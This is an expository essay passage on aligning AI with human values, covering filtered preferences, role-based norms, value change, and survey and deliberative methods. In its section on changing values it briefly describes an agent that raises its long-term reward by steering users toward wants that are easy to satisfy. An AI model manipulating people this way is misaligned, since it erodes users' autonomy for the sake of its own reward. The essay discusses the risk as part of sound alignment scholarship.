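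Harsanyi's theorem supports adding people's utilities, but he excluded antisocial preferences from the sum, meaning those that come from malice, envy, resentment or sadism. He reasoned that utilitarian morality comes from goodwill towards everyone, so it cannot require us to help one person hurt another. He also wanted to count the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully, instead of the ones they express.

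His exclusion is hard to apply to survey data, because a survey seldom reveals motives. One neighbour may oppose the marriage out of spite and another because he believes God forbids it. Harsanyi's rule would exclude the first preference and keep the second, although both count equally against the two men.

A broader rule that ignored all preferences about other people's lives would remove too much. It would discard a mother's wish for her son to be happy and a taxpayer's wish for strangers to have health care. Applied strictly, it would also delete benevolence and universalism from Schwartz's ten values.

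Correcting for missing information is less controversial, but it does not remove cruelty. As Gabriel points out, a well-informed person who reasons perfectly can still want to harm others. The modeller also has to guess what people would want if they knew more, which is especially risky for adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had little opportunity or hope may become reconciled to deprivation. But someone with few possessions may also have chosen to live that way, and a modeller who "corrects" that person's answer could be overruling a considered choice.

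Philosophers use the term "laundering preferences" for filtering out some preferences before counting the rest. Some filtering seems unavoidable, since few people would want an agent to count sadistic preferences. The danger is that the result looks like a neutral record of what people want, even though it depends on the modeller's moral judgement. A modeller can reduce this danger by publishing the filter and showing which of the agent's decisions change without it.

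Gabriel also considers aligning AI with people's interests, such as health, education and friendship. People disagree less about these, and an agent that promoted them would not help users harm themselves. But stealing can be in someone's interest and still be wrong. A designer would also have to decide whose interests count. Animals and people not yet born don't answer surveys, so their interests count in a survey-based utility function only if respondents care about them. Gabriel notes that people tend to care less about distant generations.

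### Roles instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, even after filtering. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is evidence about what matters, not the standard a system has to meet. Expected utility theory doesn't provide that standard either, because an agent with cruel preferences can maximise expected utility as consistently as one with kind preferences. Preferences also depend on context, and people may have no preference between options they can't compare on a common scale.

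Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. A good assistant recognises that it may have misunderstood the user. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without deciding for her which is best. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her harm others.

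Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people who rate a language model's responses for developers usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, much as a teacher marks an essay, and not whether they would enjoy it themselves. The two judgments can differ greatly. If developers asked users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, most might say yes, but that wouldn't show whether the model ought to write them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

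They think that when a system affects many people, those people should negotiate its norms. They expect people to agree more easily on a limited set of rules than on one scale for ranking every outcome. Companies and governments with competing interests may also accept such rules more readily than an AI that maximises everyone's total utility. When people can't agree, developers could use the norms that people would hypothetically agree on. This seems a weak point, because someone has to work out what those norms are, and a developer may conclude that people would agree with its own views.

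Defenders of preference-based methods can reply that norms leave most everyday choices open. An assistant that follows a rule to respect its user's values still has to know how much she would pay to arrive an hour earlier before it can choose her train. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely agree. They consider reward functions appropriate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value for another.

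The computer scientist Stuart Russell offers another reply. He wants AI systems to be uncertain about human preferences and to keep learning them. An uncertain agent has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, which answers the complaint that preference-based systems presume too much. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that this may prevent some dangerous behaviour, and they expect a good assistant to have the same uncertainty. But uncertainty does not help when a user clearly wants to hurt someone.

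Norms need justification as much as preferences do. An agent that followed the norm among the town's landlords would discriminate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that norms can be oppressive, and want standards for AI that nobody affected could reasonably reject. This is a better test than popularity, but surveying norms instead of preferences would not show whether a standard passes it.

In practice, developers combine the two approaches. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI made "faithfulness to human intent" the foundation of the October 2026 version but also told models to follow relevant social and professional norms. Developers and users direct the models within the limits OpenAI sets in the document. Survey-based weights could similarly be used to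 choose between the options that an agent's role permits.

### When values change

An agent with a fixed utility function keeps acting on the values people held when they were surveyed. If it was built from the European Values Study, it could be almost a decade out of date by the next round. Fixing the function may stop the agent from following a brief panic, but the agent may also keep acting on a prejudice that people have since abandoned.

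When people have only learned new facts, the modeller can update their beliefs and leave their weights alone. Changes in values are harder to handle. Suppose the commuter becomes a parent and cares much more about safety. Neither her old weights nor her new ones are mistaken, and no further information would show which should guide a decision that affects her for 20 years, such as where to buy a house.

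An agent that updates can also help cause the changes it measures. Imagine two towns where an agent spends the whole transport budget on roads or buses, whichever most residents prefer. The spending makes that option more attractive, so each year another 4% of the population comes to prefer it:

| | Prefer roads at the start | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| First town | 51% | 71% |
| Second town | 49% | 29% |

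The towns began almost the same, and each agent produced most of the majority that now supports it. Five years of surveys would still seem to confirm that each agent had done what its town wanted.

An agent could have an incentive to change people. If its reward is a user's satisfaction over many years, it does better when she comes to want things that are easy to provide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how an assistant that collects rewards across many tasks may similarly steer users towards instructions that are easier to satisfy. They suggest that it should not rank futures with different sequences of tasks against each other, so that it has no reason to prefer the easier sequences. How to build this into large systems remains unclear.

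A city could keep the agent out of some neighbourhoods and compare how residents' values develop there and elsewhere. This would show whether the agent had changed people's values, but not whether the change was acceptable. Values can change through good arguments or through addiction, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is not obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Under a cautious rule, the agent would make large changes only if people approve of them by both their earlier and their later values.

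### Surveys and deliberation

Surveys record opinions that people may never have had to defend. In a deliberative exercise, participants receive information, question experts and discuss the issue before they answer. AI companies and public bodies have recently tried both methods.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

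The 80% figure may overstate public support for the rules. OpenAI chose the prompts, participants ranked answers without reviewing the Model Spec itself, and the model that applied the Spec had already learned from data on human preferences. Participants also judged each case in isolation, so they could, for example, favour allowing erotica without considering how to protect children.

Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal review decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company changed its guidance on political content for a broad audience but refused or deferred proposals on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI had reasons to overrule its respondents, including the risk of mass manipulation, which respondents couldn't see from single prompts. But it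 did not check the final proposals with them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has since reorganised the whole Model Spec.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative exercise in November 2025 with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India read balanced briefing materials, questioned experts and discussed AI agents in small groups online. They preferred agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. But they were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. A single survey question about whether agents should handle money could easily miss that condition.

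Participants also wanted agents to adapt to their culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they preferred agents to ask about their culture rather than infer it from their location or language. This preference counts against giving someone an agent with her country's average value weights, even if the averages are accurate. Neither Stanford's account nor Meta's mentions any change that a company made as a result of the forum.

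Deliberation does not guarantee good answers, since a panel can share the prejudices of its society. It is also hard to know how much the discussion itself changed people's minds. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a separate exercise on AI regulation, held in October 2025, that compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups. The comparison helps separate the effect of deliberation from that of news events.

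Deliberation takes far more of each person's time than a survey. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. These recommendations are considered advice, and the county still has to decide whether to follow them.

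To reduce this dependence on whoever commissions the exercise, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. That independence would make it harder for a company to choose the questions or keep only the convenient answers. The assembly would still need some way to make companies comply.

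Surveys and panels can also be used for different questions. In the kidney exchange, for example, a panel that included patients and doctors could decide whether drinking should affect who gets a transplant. Researchers could then survey a much larger group to estimate weights for the features the panel allowed. If the panel excluded drinking, the algorithm would ignore it, even if nearly every survey respondent wanted it to count.
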